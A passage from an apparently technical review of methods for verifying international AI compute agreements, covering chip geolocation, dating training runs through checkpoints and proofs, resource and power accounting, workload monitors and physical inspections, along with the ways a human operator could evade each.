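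A host can always add delay, so a slow reply proves little about where a machine is. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that regulators assume the machine is in a forbidden location if the delay does not rule one out. They also warn that a private cable or a satellite link can be faster than the ordinary internet. If the verifier converts delays into distances using typical internet speeds, such a link makes the chip appear closer than it is. Even the fibre formula can underestimate the maximum distance, because radio signals travel at nearly the full speed of light. At that speed, a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds allows a distance of 118 kilometres.

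Delay checks are fairly cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that changing the chips' firmware would cost under $1 million and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own.

These checks locate whatever sent the reply. If a chip signs the nonce with its own key, they locate the key, but an answer that takes eight seconds to generate may come from elsewhere. If the owner copies the key into a second device, that device can reply from the approved building while the chip works in another country.

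*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a chip by small manufacturing differences instead of a key. A program has the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. The verifier prevents replay by sending a new random seed each time, which changes the race. It then compares the result with recordings made before the chip was sold.

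In a test with 24 H200 chips and two seeds, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs always did. But the verifier can use each seed only once per chip and has to record the answers in advance. With eight recordings per seed, as in the test, and 2.9 seconds per run, preparing one challenge a day for five years would take nearly twelve hours per chip.

The length of each run also weakens the distance limit. Tee and Happel note that an owner could speed up the program, for example by overclocking the chip, and use the time saved to hide the delay from a more distant chip. A 1% gain would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel to a chip 2,900 kilometres away and back. The verifier could measure the distance with a separate, faster question, but a decoy in the approved building could answer that question while the distant chip supplied the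 fingerprint.

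## Dating the steps of a training run

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows small training runs and some larger approved ones, so a prover may need to show when a permitted run took place. Without reliable dates, the prover could train a permitted model in March, claim the run took place in April, and use the chips for something else that month. Training is easier to date than inference in one respect, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. A run is therefore a long, fixed sequence of states, and the prover can commit to them as the run produces them.

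### A checkpoint every 1,000 steps

In each step, the software takes a batch of training examples, measures how badly the model predicts them (the loss), and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss:

*W*ₜ₊₁ = *W*ₜ − η · ∇*L*(*W*ₜ, *B*ₜ)

Here *W*ₜ is the set of all weights before the step, and *B*ₜ is the batch. The gradient ∇*L* is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the adjustment.

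A model with a single weight *w* shows why the order of the data matters. Suppose the loss for an example *d* is (*w* − *d*)²/2, so the gradient is *w* − *d*, and the learning rate is 0.5. If the weight starts at 0, training on the examples 4 and then 8 moves it to 2 and then to 5. In the opposite order, training on 8 moves it to 4, and training on 4 then leaves it unchanged.

Trainers routinely save checkpoints of a model's weights so that they can resume after a failure. Suppose a permitted run of 18,000 steps starts at 06:00 and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or once an hour. The prover sends the verifier a hash of each checkpoint as soon as it is saved.

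| Checkpoint | Steps since the previous one | Hash reaches the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| *W*₀ | None (starting weights) | 06:00 |
| *W*₁₀₀₀ | 1 to 1,000 | 07:00 |
| … | … | … |
| *W*₇₀₀₀ | 6,001 to 7,000 | 13:00 |
| *W*₈₀₀₀ | 7,001 to 8,000 | 14:00 |
| … | … | … |
| *W*₁₈₀₀₀ | 17,001 to 18,000 | 24:00 |

After the run, the verifier picks a few segments at random, say the third, eighth and fifteenth. For the eighth, the prover gives the secure facility the weights at step 7,000, the batches in order, the settings and random seeds, and the optimiser state (running averages that most training software keeps for each weight). The facility trains for 1,000 steps and compares the result with *W*₈₀₀₀. If they match, steps 7,001 to 8,000 had finished by 14:00. They must also have come after step 7,000, because they start from the weights it produced. A log of separate answers does not establish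 the order of the work in this way.

Rerunning three of eighteen segments takes a sixth of the whole run's compute. For a run of 10²⁴ operations, that would itself be a large training run, so a real log would need shorter segments. *Trusting What You Cannot See* uses its blocks of layers for training too, and divides the run into groups of steps. The provider hashes the activations and gradients between blocks, and the weights and optimiser state between groups of steps. A TEE can then rerun, for example, four layers for three steps.

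Rounding errors make even an honest rerun drift away from the record. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measure the drift relative to how far the weights moved:

*e* = ‖*Ŵ* − *W*′‖ / ‖*Ŵ* − *W*‖

where *W* is the starting checkpoint, *W*′ the committed end, and *Ŵ* the end that the rerun reaches. An honest segment scores close to 0. A segment in which the prover did nothing, and committed to the same weights twice, scores 1. In tests on an image classifier, the GPU routines were so hard to reproduce that the tolerance had to be as high as 0.84 in some runs. In one case the trainer stopped after 35 of a segment's 50 steps. The segment scored 0.58 and passed, because the limit for that run was 0.65.

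### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of log to settle disputes over who had trained a model. A thief may have the final weights but not the history that led to them. The trainer records the weights every *k* steps, along with the settings, the order of the data and a hash of each batch. The trainer then encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it, and either timestamps it or publishes it in a public ledger, so that nobody can copy the proof and claim to have published it first.

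The verifier first tests statistically whether the starting weights look random. If the run started from an existing model, the verifier also needs that model's proof, and those of any earlier models, back to a random start. It then reruns the intervals in which the weights changed most, because Jia and colleagues expected forgeries to be easiest to detect there. The timestamp covers the finished record, so it gives a single latest possible date for the whole run.

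Later work found that a trainer could produce valid-looking proofs without doing the declared training, so newer protocols leave the trainer fewer choices. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that the starting weights come from a public random generator and a short seed, and that the trainer commit to the data and settings before the first step. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, also use the seed to set the order of the data. Nguyen and colleagues note that the verifier should also check that each segment starts from the weights that ended the previous one and that the last segment ends in the submitted model, which requires only comparing hashes. They also select segments at random after the trainer has committed, instead of choosing those with the largest weight changes.

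The opponent is also different. Jia and colleagues wanted forging a proof to cost at least as much as training the model, which is enough to deter a thief. But Shavit points out that someone hiding a forbidden run might pay twice the cost of training to conceal it.

### Snapshots taken by the chip

In Shavit's design, firmware (the chip's built-in control software) interrupts the chip at random moments the prover does not control and hashes the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The firmware stores the hash on the chip, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. If the moments were predictable, the prover could swap in other weights just beforehand. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips and ask the prover for the training record behind each hash.

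A snapshot ties weights to a particular chip at a particular time, whereas the hashes in the hourly log could have been computed anywhere. The firmware can also log the prover's commitment to its data and settings when the run starts. If the log shows the commitment came before the snapshot, the prover cannot have chosen the data and settings to fit the snapshot, because it did not yet know which weights the chip would record.

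Shavit assumes that each chip saves one snapshot every ten days on average. At that rate, a forbidden run on 16,000 chips for 17.5 hours would leave snapshots on about 7% of them, or roughly 1,100 chips. If the 16,000 chips were part of a stock of 100,000, inspectors would have to examine about 265 chips at random for a 95% chance of finding a snapshot from the run. The prover would then have to explain the weights it was taken from.

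The design depends on firmware that the prover possesses. Shavit accepts that a well-funded prover could defeat the firmware's protection, and relies on physical inspection to find the damage that most such attacks leave. The firmware must also locate the weights in memory, and it has no simple way to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. The paper presents the design as a list of problems to solve, and nobody had built the system when the paper came out.

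### Testing what the model has just seen

Rerunning segments is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that could cover every segment. They found that a language model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and that the effect fades as training continues. They define the memorisation of an example *d* by weights *W* as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*

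Held-out text comes from the same source, but the trainer never trains on it. *M* should jump between *W*₇₀₀₀ and *W*₈₀₀₀ for an example in the eighth segment.

To check the declared order, the verifier estimates the median jump between those checkpoints for examples from the whole training set, then samples examples from the segment and counts how many jump by more than the median. If the declared order were false, each sampled example would have an even chance of exceeding the median. In a sample of 100, about 50 would exceed it, and 70 or more would do so by luck only about once in 25,000 tests.

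A second test estimates how much of the declared data the trainer skipped. Skipped examples should behave like held-out text, so if a tenth of the held-out examples fall below some level, about a tenth of the skipped examples should too. If 5% of the segment's examples fall below that level, the trainer skipped at most about half of the segment, and that limit assumes every example in the 5% was skipped.

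The 18,000-step log above uses the step count and checkpoint interval of the paper's main experiment, which trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens. The memorisation pattern appeared there and in published checkpoints of three open Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. It was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. Using 1% of the data, the tests detected fake checkpoints made by blending two real ones, and they distinguished honest segments from ones in which the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the data. The verifier computes losses for four 1% samples, each taking about a third of the compute needed to train on the same text, so the tests use about 1.3% of the compute of the training run.

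Undeclared extra data is harder to find, because the verifier cannot test examples it does not know about. The memorisation test missed it even when the researchers added 50% more text to a segment, but the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and a rerun confirmed the deviation. Choi and colleagues say that a modest addition to a few segments would escape all their tests. This matters for a limit on total operations, because training on extra data uses more operations.

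### Releasing the seed in stages

Choi and colleagues derive the seed *s* from the data itself:

*s* = H(H(*d*₁) ‖ H(*d*₂) ‖ … ‖ H(*d*ₙ) ‖ *u*)

where *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the training examples and *u* is a 32-bit number the prover chooses, so that it can repeat an experiment with different seeds. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter of one example produces an unrelated order, so the prover cannot easily find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints. But nothing in the formula is new on the day of the run. The prover would get the same seed in March as in April.

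A fresh challenge can date the start of a run. If the verifier adds a random value at 06:00, the starting weights and everything after them depend on it. This takes the trainer almost no extra work, but it doesn't date the later steps. A prover with faster hardware elsewhere could finish all 18,000 steps by noon and send the remaining hashes on the hour, freeing its chips for the rest of the day.

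To prevent this, the verifier can release the randomness in stages:

1. Before the run, the prover commits to its data, code and settings.
2. At 06:00 the verifier releases a random value *r*₀, which determines the starting weights and the batches for the first 1,000 steps.
3. When the prover reaches step 1,000, it sends *C*₁, a hash of the weights and optimiser state.
4. The verifier notes the time and releases *r*₁. The prover computes *s*₁ = H(*C*₁ ‖ *r*₁), which selects the batches for the next 1,000 steps.
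5. The two sides repeat this at every checkpoint, and the verifier later has some segments rerun.

Steps 7,001 to 8,000 must then have run between 13:00 and 14:00. Although a prover running inference can prepare everything that comes before the nonce, in training it could prepare at most part of step 7,001, because that step's batch changes the weights that every later step starts from. The seed should also decide which examples go into each segment, as well as their order, because the memorisation test can detect only whether an example belongs to the right segment.

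Each bracket spans an hour, so a prover whose hidden cluster runs three times as fast would finish each segment in twenty minutes. More frequent checkpoints narrow the brackets but do not remove this advantage.

The trainer has to pause while it hashes the checkpoint and waits for the next random value. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) reports that hashing the weights and optimiser state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 processor. Doing this once an hour would take up 0.4% of the training time. The trainer could avoid the pause by using each random value one segment later, but this would widen the bracket to two hours. The trainer would also lose some control over the order of its data. Many trainers save their best data for last, so the seed would have to shuffle data only within stages declared beforehand. After a crash, the trainer would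 have to resume with the same seed, because otherwise it could keep asking for new ones until it got one it liked.

The prover also has to store every checkpoint the verifier might still request. Nguyen and colleagues propose choosing which segments to check after each epoch (one pass through the data), so that the prover can delete the other checkpoints. In their measurements, this cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17. However, if the total number of checks is fixed, a prover who has seen the last one can invent the rest of the run without being caught. They therefore suggest deciding independently for each segment whether to check it, always with the same probability.

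No published work seems to test seeds that a verifier releases in stages, though several papers describe parts of the idea. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) draws its batches from a shared public seed, which could date the start of training if a beacon published the seed after the trainer had committed to its data. When a customer supplies the training data, as in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, the provider cannot begin before the data arrives. Reinforcement learning needs another approach, because the model generates much of its own training text, which nobody can commit to beforehand. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their method. The verifier could perhaps supply the sampling seed for the generated text, as it would for inference.

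### Reproducible and refereed runs

Cankaya's exact-replay experiments covered only inference, but Arun and colleagues wrote versions of common GPU routines that add numbers in the same order on every type of chip. They use these routines in Verde, a system in which a customer gives the same training job to two providers and gets the correct result as long as one is honest.

If the results differ, a referee looks for the first step where the two runs diverged. Suppose both providers saved 20 checkpoints during the 18,000 steps. Comparing the hashes of these checkpoints narrows the dispute to 900 steps. The providers rerun those steps, again saving 20 checkpoints, which narrows it to 45 steps. Repeating the process narrows it to three steps and then to one. By then, each provider has rerun about 950 steps, or 5% of the run. For the disputed step, the providers send hashes of the inputs and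 outputs of every operation, and the referee recomputes only the first operation that differs.

Using two providers costs at least twice as much as using one, and both need the data, which a state is unlikely to share with a rival. If the providers agreed, that would show the result was correct, but both could have copied it from an older run. An inspector could still use the dispute procedure when the secure facility's rerun disagrees with the prover's log.

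Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record every step instead of every thousandth. For each update, their software hashes the batch, the optimiser state, and a compressed version of the weights before and after, then adds the signed record to a chain. It also replays about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, during the run. If the prover sent each record out immediately, the verifier could establish the latest time at which each step could have happened. The weak point is the signing program, which runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can neither alter it nor extract its secrets. That assumption may be acceptable for a research leaderboard, which is what they built the system for, but two rival states would be unlikely to accept it.

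In *OVIG* (2026), the provider posts its commitments to a blockchain at the end of training, and only then does the system pick intervals to audit. The commitments therefore date the end of the run but not the steps before it. The protocol also relies on an honest majority in a committee of checkers and does not keep the data private during a dispute.

| Work | Largest model in the tests | Cost to the trainer | Still missing |
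|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | Storing checkpoints and seeds | A way to keep data and weights from the verifier |
| Arun and colleagues | 1 billion parameters, for the reproducible routines | About 60% more time on an A100, and a second provider | Protection against two dishonest providers |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 parameters | Storing one epoch of checkpoints | The ledger that would hold the commitments |
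| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A signing program that the trainer does not host |

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Proving a training step in zero knowledge is harder than proving a model's answer, because the proof must also cover the gradients and the weight update. Earlier systems have done this for fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model. One took about 250 seconds per step on a 13-billion-parameter model, but it trained only a small part of the model and used whole-number arithmetic instead of the GPU's own.

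*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to scale this up to the largest models. Before the run, the trainer publishes one hash that covers a private specification of the training step, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor then picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the trainer must run the first step on those examples and prove that it followed the specification. Since the auditor picks them after the trainer has committed, nobody can have computed that step in advance, and every later state is computed from it.

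During the run, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate numbers per layer at every step, and network taps hash the messages between servers. The auditor can challenge any step. The trainer then reloads the stored weights, repeats the step on its GPUs, and feeds the results into a proof program that checks a random sample of them against the hashes. With 4,605 sampled entries, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of entries is about 10⁻²⁰. Checking a sample instead of repeating the whole step inside the proof program reduces the work of proving by a factor of about 100,000, by the paper's estimate.

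The proof can also carry a running total of operations:

*F*ₜ = *F*ₜ₋₁ + operations in step *t*, with *F*ₜ ≤ the declared limit

For an agreement with a limit of 10²⁴, this is close to what an inspector needs to know about a declared run, and the trainer would not have to reveal its model's design.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues aim for an overhead below 10%. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate 2 to 10%, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of that comes from making the GPUs' results reproducible, which they estimate at 1.6 to 8.2% based on a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Hashing would add 0.5 to 1.5%. Each copy of the weights takes 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. If a step lasted ten seconds, the auditor would have about 17 minutes to challenge it before the trainer had to rebuild it from an older checkpoint.

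No one has yet built the complete system. The proposal lists thirteen open problems and estimates that a working prototype would take about three years if researchers make progress on them in parallel. The riskiest problem is constructing a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a model with at least a million parameters. If that proves impossible, researchers will have to rethink the protocol. Another problem is matching the messages on the network cables with the numbers in the specification. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres, and the taps cannot capture traffic between GPUs inside one server.

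The auditor's random choice sets the earliest time the run could have started, but it sets no separate earliest time for later steps, because the trainer's own commitment determines the order of all later data. A trainer could therefore work ahead on other hardware, store the hashes and network messages, and send them on the expected schedule. If the auditor chose new examples at every checkpoint, the trainer could work ahead by at most one segment.

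## What else the hardware could have been doing

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model's answer, sent at 14:00:08, passes every check, and a sealed session ties it to one H100. Generating the 270 tokens took about 3.8 × 10¹³ operations. The chip can perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations in eight seconds, so the proof accounts for about 0.5% of the operations the chip could have performed in that time.

A chip can switch between jobs many times a second or run two at once, so to show completeness (that nothing else ran), the prover has to account for the other 99.5%.

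Cankaya and colleagues' gateway is meant to stop undeclared results from leaving the building, but a job that sends nothing out produces no traffic for it to check. The verifier therefore also has to account for how the machines' computing capacity was used.

### Adding up the declared work

In resource accounting, the verifier adds up the operations, memory and data movement that the declared jobs needed, and subtracts each total from what the hardware could have supplied. The remainder is an upper limit on undeclared work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this accounting as a way to support negative claims, for example that certain operations did not take place.

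Suppose 16,000 H100s serve the 70-billion-parameter model for an hour. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in the hour. The logged average is 10 million tokens per chip, excluding tokens that came from a cache. At 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, that is 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip, or 39% of capacity, which leaves 61%.

An honest prover would object that chips serving customers never reach their peak rate. To write an answer, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new token, and its arithmetic units spend much of that time waiting. If the declared work of *D* operations runs at a fraction η of the peak rate *P*, the spare time in a period *T* is

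*T* − *D* / (η*P*)

The verifier does not know η exactly. The table shows the effect of three values, assuming hidden training would run at 40% of the peak rate. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* cites 38 to 43% for training Llama 3 405B.

| Efficiency of declared work (η) | Time it occupies each chip | Spare time per hour | Time for hidden training to reach 10²⁴ operations |
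|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,500 seconds | 100 seconds (3%) | 65 days |
| 50% | 2,800 seconds | 800 seconds (22%) | 8 days |
| 60% | 2,333 seconds | 1,267 seconds (35%) | 5 days |

If the verifier knows only that η lies between 40% and 60%, it has to assume 60%, since the prover may have better software than it admits. An honest prover with only 100 spare seconds therefore cannot prove that it didn't have 1,267. The verifier can narrow the range for η by rerunning some declared jobs on the same type of chip, with the recorded batch sizes, and timing them.

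The table also assumes that the two jobs run one at a time. A hidden job running alongside the declared one could use the arithmetic units while the declared job waited for memory. The strict limit on hidden operations is therefore still 61% of capacity, unless the verifier can show that the hidden job would have run short of another resource.

A shortage of free memory could limit undeclared training, but it offers little protection in a large cluster. Suppose the declared weights and caches fill 76 of the 80 gigabytes on each chip. Conventional training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights and optimiser state, so the free memory in one eight-chip server has room for a model of at most 2 billion parameters. Across the whole cluster, however, the free memory adds up to 64 terabytes, enough for 4 trillion parameters. The servers would have to exchange data constantly to use this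 combined memory, so limits on the links between them matter more than the amount of free memory.

### What a power meter can exclude

Every operation takes energy, so a meter on the power supply offers a check on the total that does not rely on the prover's software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work such a meter would fail to exclude. They call this β and measure it in machines, where one machine is everything the chip could do in the declared number format. It is the smaller of two limits:

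β = min [ (*h* · (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) + *o*) / *r*ₕ , (1 − *h*) · γ ]

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The energy per declared operation lies between *r*ₘᵢₙ and *r*ₘₐₓ, and *r*ₕ is the lowest possible energy per hidden operation. *o* is the uncertainty about idle power, spread over the chip's full capacity. γ is the peak speed of the hidden work relative to the declared work.

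Energy and time both limit hidden work. The verifier has to allow for declared work that used *r*ₘₐₓ of energy per operation, and if it really used *r*ₘᵢₙ, the difference could have powered something else. Hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

On an Nvidia A100, declared operations on 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). Hidden operations on 8-bit numbers took as little as 0.51 picojoules and can run up to twice as fast. The uncertainty about idle power was 41 watts, or about 0.13 picojoules per operation. If the declared work used 42% of the machine's 16-bit capacity (*h* = 0.42), the energy and time limits on hidden work would both equal 1.16 times that capacity. A meter alone therefore cannot rule out that much hidden work.

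That figure combines several worst cases that may never occur together. When Kimpson and colleagues built a disguised workload and ran it, they hid 0.41 of a machine. Extra knowledge or assumptions lower the upper limit:

| What the verifier knows or assumes, cumulatively | Hidden work it cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| The declared number format | 1.16 machines |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from reruns at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
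| Hidden operations cost at least as much as in two measured blocks of a real language model | 0.071 |
| The chip had a job loaded throughout | 0.059 |

The drop to 0.34 requires a trustworthy reading of the chip's clock speed, and no method of getting one is ready to deploy. Without that reading, reruns leave the limit near 1. Kimpson and colleagues took their measurements on A100s in a single cluster, using the chips' own energy counters, and have no formula yet for a whole data centre. If the lowest figure, 0.059, nevertheless applied to 16,000 H100s, hidden work could reach 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days.

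### Filling the remainder with software

A verifier could try to use up the spare capacity instead of measuring it. An informal research note from December 2025 examines whether a prover could use only software and cryptography to show that its hardware did little besides one agreed computation. In the note's simplest model, the prover has one processor and a fixed amount of memory, and the verifier has a hundred times as much. A second version adds processing speed and connection bandwidth, which lets the verifier set deadlines. A more realistic model has a GPU, an ordinary processor and a disk, each with its own speed. The note defers the case of several GPUs.

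Verification is easiest when the hardware is supposed to be running no computation at all. As in the earliest erasure protocol, the verifier fills the memory with random bits, here 99% of it, and asks for them back at the end, leaving only 1% free for a hidden job. A program can still use the occupied memory if it restores the contents afterwards, for example by adding a number to every entry and later subtracting it. This is known as catalytic computation, and according to the note, it is unlikely to help a cheating prover much.

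In a timed version, the prover generates the data from a short seed, as in the later erasure protocols. The verifier then sends one fresh seed after another. Each seed selects bits from across the whole memory, and the prover must report whether the number of ones among them is odd or even, within twice the time an honest machine needs. Reading a single memory location takes almost no work, but each of these questions requires a pass through all the data, so a steady stream of them also keeps the processor busy.

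An H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes of memory once. A disk that supplies 10 gigabytes a second could deliver only about half a gigabyte in twice that time, so moving part of the data to a disk gains the prover little. The note expresses less confidence about the case where the prover's CPU computes part of each reply. It suggests questions based on matrix multiplication, where GPUs have a much larger advantage over CPUs, but reports no test on a real chip.

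Allowing inference while excluding everything else is far harder. The note proposes that the verifier scramble the memory's contents and supply an obfuscated program, whose workings the prover cannot read. The program would unscramble a small part of the memory, perform one step and scramble the result again, so the prover could run nothing else on that data. Known obfuscation methods would slow the computation enormously, and the scheme's security is conjectural.

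The author also doubts that the problem needs a software solution. If an agreement bans all computing, inspectors can check power and cooling to confirm that the chips are off. If it allows inference with an agreed model, two governments could put the chips somewhere neutral, such as Greenland, and have a technician from each side set up every server together. The author therefore thinks the top priority is to find out whether software alone is the best solution to any real verification problem.

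### Limits based on frozen weights

A less demanding approach leaves the spare capacity in place but makes it nearly useless for training. In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (ICML 2026), the prover first commits to a frozen set of weights and the inference code. Anyone who holds these can then reproduce any answer from a small input with little computing. Inference has this property naturally, but the paper argues that frontier training cannot have it.

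Suppose an agreement allows up to a million tokens of input for each answer from the 70-billion-parameter model. That much input takes up 2.25 megabytes, and processing it takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, most of them for attention. A training run of 10²⁴ operations, declared as one job, would need nearly 700,000 times as many operations. If the prover declared each training step as a separate job, each could stay within the operation limit, but its input would be too large. Each step starts from the current weights and optimiser state, which would have to count as input because the frozen commitment does not contain them. At 16 bytes per parameter, they take up 1.1 terabytes, about 500,000 times the input allowance.

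The verifier can enforce such limits through random reruns, without reading the prover's code or seeing its weights. The paper argues that a prover could not carry out a frontier training run and still pass its protocols, even with training methods designed to evade them. The margin is much narrower for small changes to an existing model. Fine-tuning 100 million added weights needs only 1.6 gigabytes of state, though that is still about 700 times the allowance. The agreement would also have to control when the prover may replace the frozen weights, because each replacement could include the results of hidden training.

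Lucid Computing's design builds on similar ideas but needs no reruns. It divides a data centre into pods, each just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model. In its example, a pod is a rack of 72 GB200 chips serving a model of about 6 trillion parameters. At full speed the rack reads about 450,000 prompt tokens a second and writes about 100,000. Text at that rate takes only a few megabytes a second, and a heavy load of images takes up to 60. A device on the rack's outside link limits traffic to 125 megabytes a second in each direction, and a router sends each request to a randomly chosen pod, so pods cannot easily pass intermediate results to one another.

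Training a model ten times as large would need at least 480 terabytes for the weights and optimiser state, which would fill the fast memory of 36 racks. Sending all of that data over one such link would take 44 days. Lucid Computing estimates that the restrictions would multiply the chips or time needed for the run by at least 350. That estimate comes from an AI-generated analysis, not from an experiment. A link ten times as fast would reduce the estimate tenfold.

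The cap is much less effective against smaller runs. By Lucid Computing's figures, one rack can train at about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so it could reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 40 days without exchanging any data with other racks.

Reinforcement learning could also make hidden training harder to detect, because much of it consists of inference, in which the model generates attempts at a task for later scoring. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a developer could generate attempts on the 95% of its compute that inspectors monitor and do the training on a hidden 5%. The monitored chips would pass inspection because they would be doing real inference.

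### Recognising declared work by its current

The total energy a chip used limits how much work it could have done, and the pattern of its current may show what kind of work it did. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensing coil to a supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 samples a second. The recordings covered idle periods, inference, training and work unrelated to AI.

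Software divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers that capture its rhythm and frequencies but not its strength. Kimpson fitted a model only to permitted work (reading prompts, writing answers and idling) and used separate recordings of permitted work to set the threshold above which a window counts as unusual. The monitor raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

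The tests included undisguised training and training disguised in five ways, such as alternating it with inference or running both at once. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, although it had never been given an example of one. On a day of recordings reserved for testing, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds, and the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds.

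The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was active for only 28 minutes of that time, so the rate of false alarms during inference is still uncertain and could be as high as 6.3 an hour at the 95% confidence level. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 1,800 an hour across 16,000 chips. An alarm also shows only that the work differed from the declaration. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time.

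The method depends on the quality of its reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time, which a verifier would notice. Training during the recording is more dangerous, because the monitor may then accept hidden training later without raising false alarms on honest work that would reveal the mistake. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and afterwards check that the monitor reacts to known training, including kinds that closely resemble the permitted work. The reference should also span several days, because with one taken from a few minutes of a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of permitted answer-writing on other days.

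All the AI workloads used a model with 168 million parameters, about 1/400 the size of the one in the running example. Kimpson did not test one probe on several chips, a service with many models and changing demand, or an operator who adjusts the disguise to evade the detector. A frontier training run also divides its work among thousands of chips, and nobody knows whether each chip's share would still be detectable.

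### Wipes, cables and guards

Memory wipes leave the spare capacity in place but limit how long a hidden job can build on its own results. Suppose the prover must wipe every rack daily, prove the erasure, and may then reload only the committed weights. The 40-day run inside a single rack would lose its progress each day unless it first sent its state elsewhere. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that state is 1.1 terabytes, which would take two and a half hours to send over a link of 125 megabytes a second and as long to bring back. Wipes are therefore most effective with a lower bandwidth cap, or with network taps that would expose an unexplained transfer of that size.

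Physical isolation blocks the routes that taps and caps do not cover. Removing the fast network between racks confines a hidden job to one rack, unless someone adds a cable or a wireless link. In Cankaya's proposed system, inspectors continuously monitor who enters the building, which devices they handle and how the taps are wired. The verifier's sensors monitor for suspicious radio or acoustic signals and send out only an alarm. Inspections also support the accounting, because the capacity figure is correct only if the inspectors know how many chips the building contains.

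### Tests of combined systems in 2026

Most researchers expect to need several of these methods at once. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reaches that conclusion and adds that many of the approaches are not ready for use at scale. Cankaya published a combined design in June as a working paper and invites others to find mistakes in it. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR tests on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing has not yet built its traffic limits.

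Adversarial testing of recomputation systems had not begun when Amodo reviewed the field, according to Lucid Computing. The review also found that work on secure recomputation servers, reliably installing taps and physical security was behind schedule.

Lucid Computing plans a test on sixteen H100s that will cover claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. The host institute will plan attacks ranging from falsified power readings to physical tampering, without showing Lucid Computing the plan first. One goal is to estimate computation from power to within 10%. On 16,000 H100s, an unexplained 10% would be enough for 10²⁴ operations in about a week. Lucid Computing says nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips.

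Such tests also have to establish how often honest systems fail. Cankaya points out that a verifier cannot tell from a mismatched hash whether the cause was cheating, a flipped memory bit or an error in the checking software. If a cheating prover can plausibly blame a malfunction, detection is a much weaker deterrent.

None of these methods applies to a data centre the inspectors do not know about. A hidden site with 160 H100s, 1% of the example cluster, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about ten weeks at full speed. Finding it would depend on intelligence work, whistleblowers and audits, because the declared sites' logs could still be complete and accurate.
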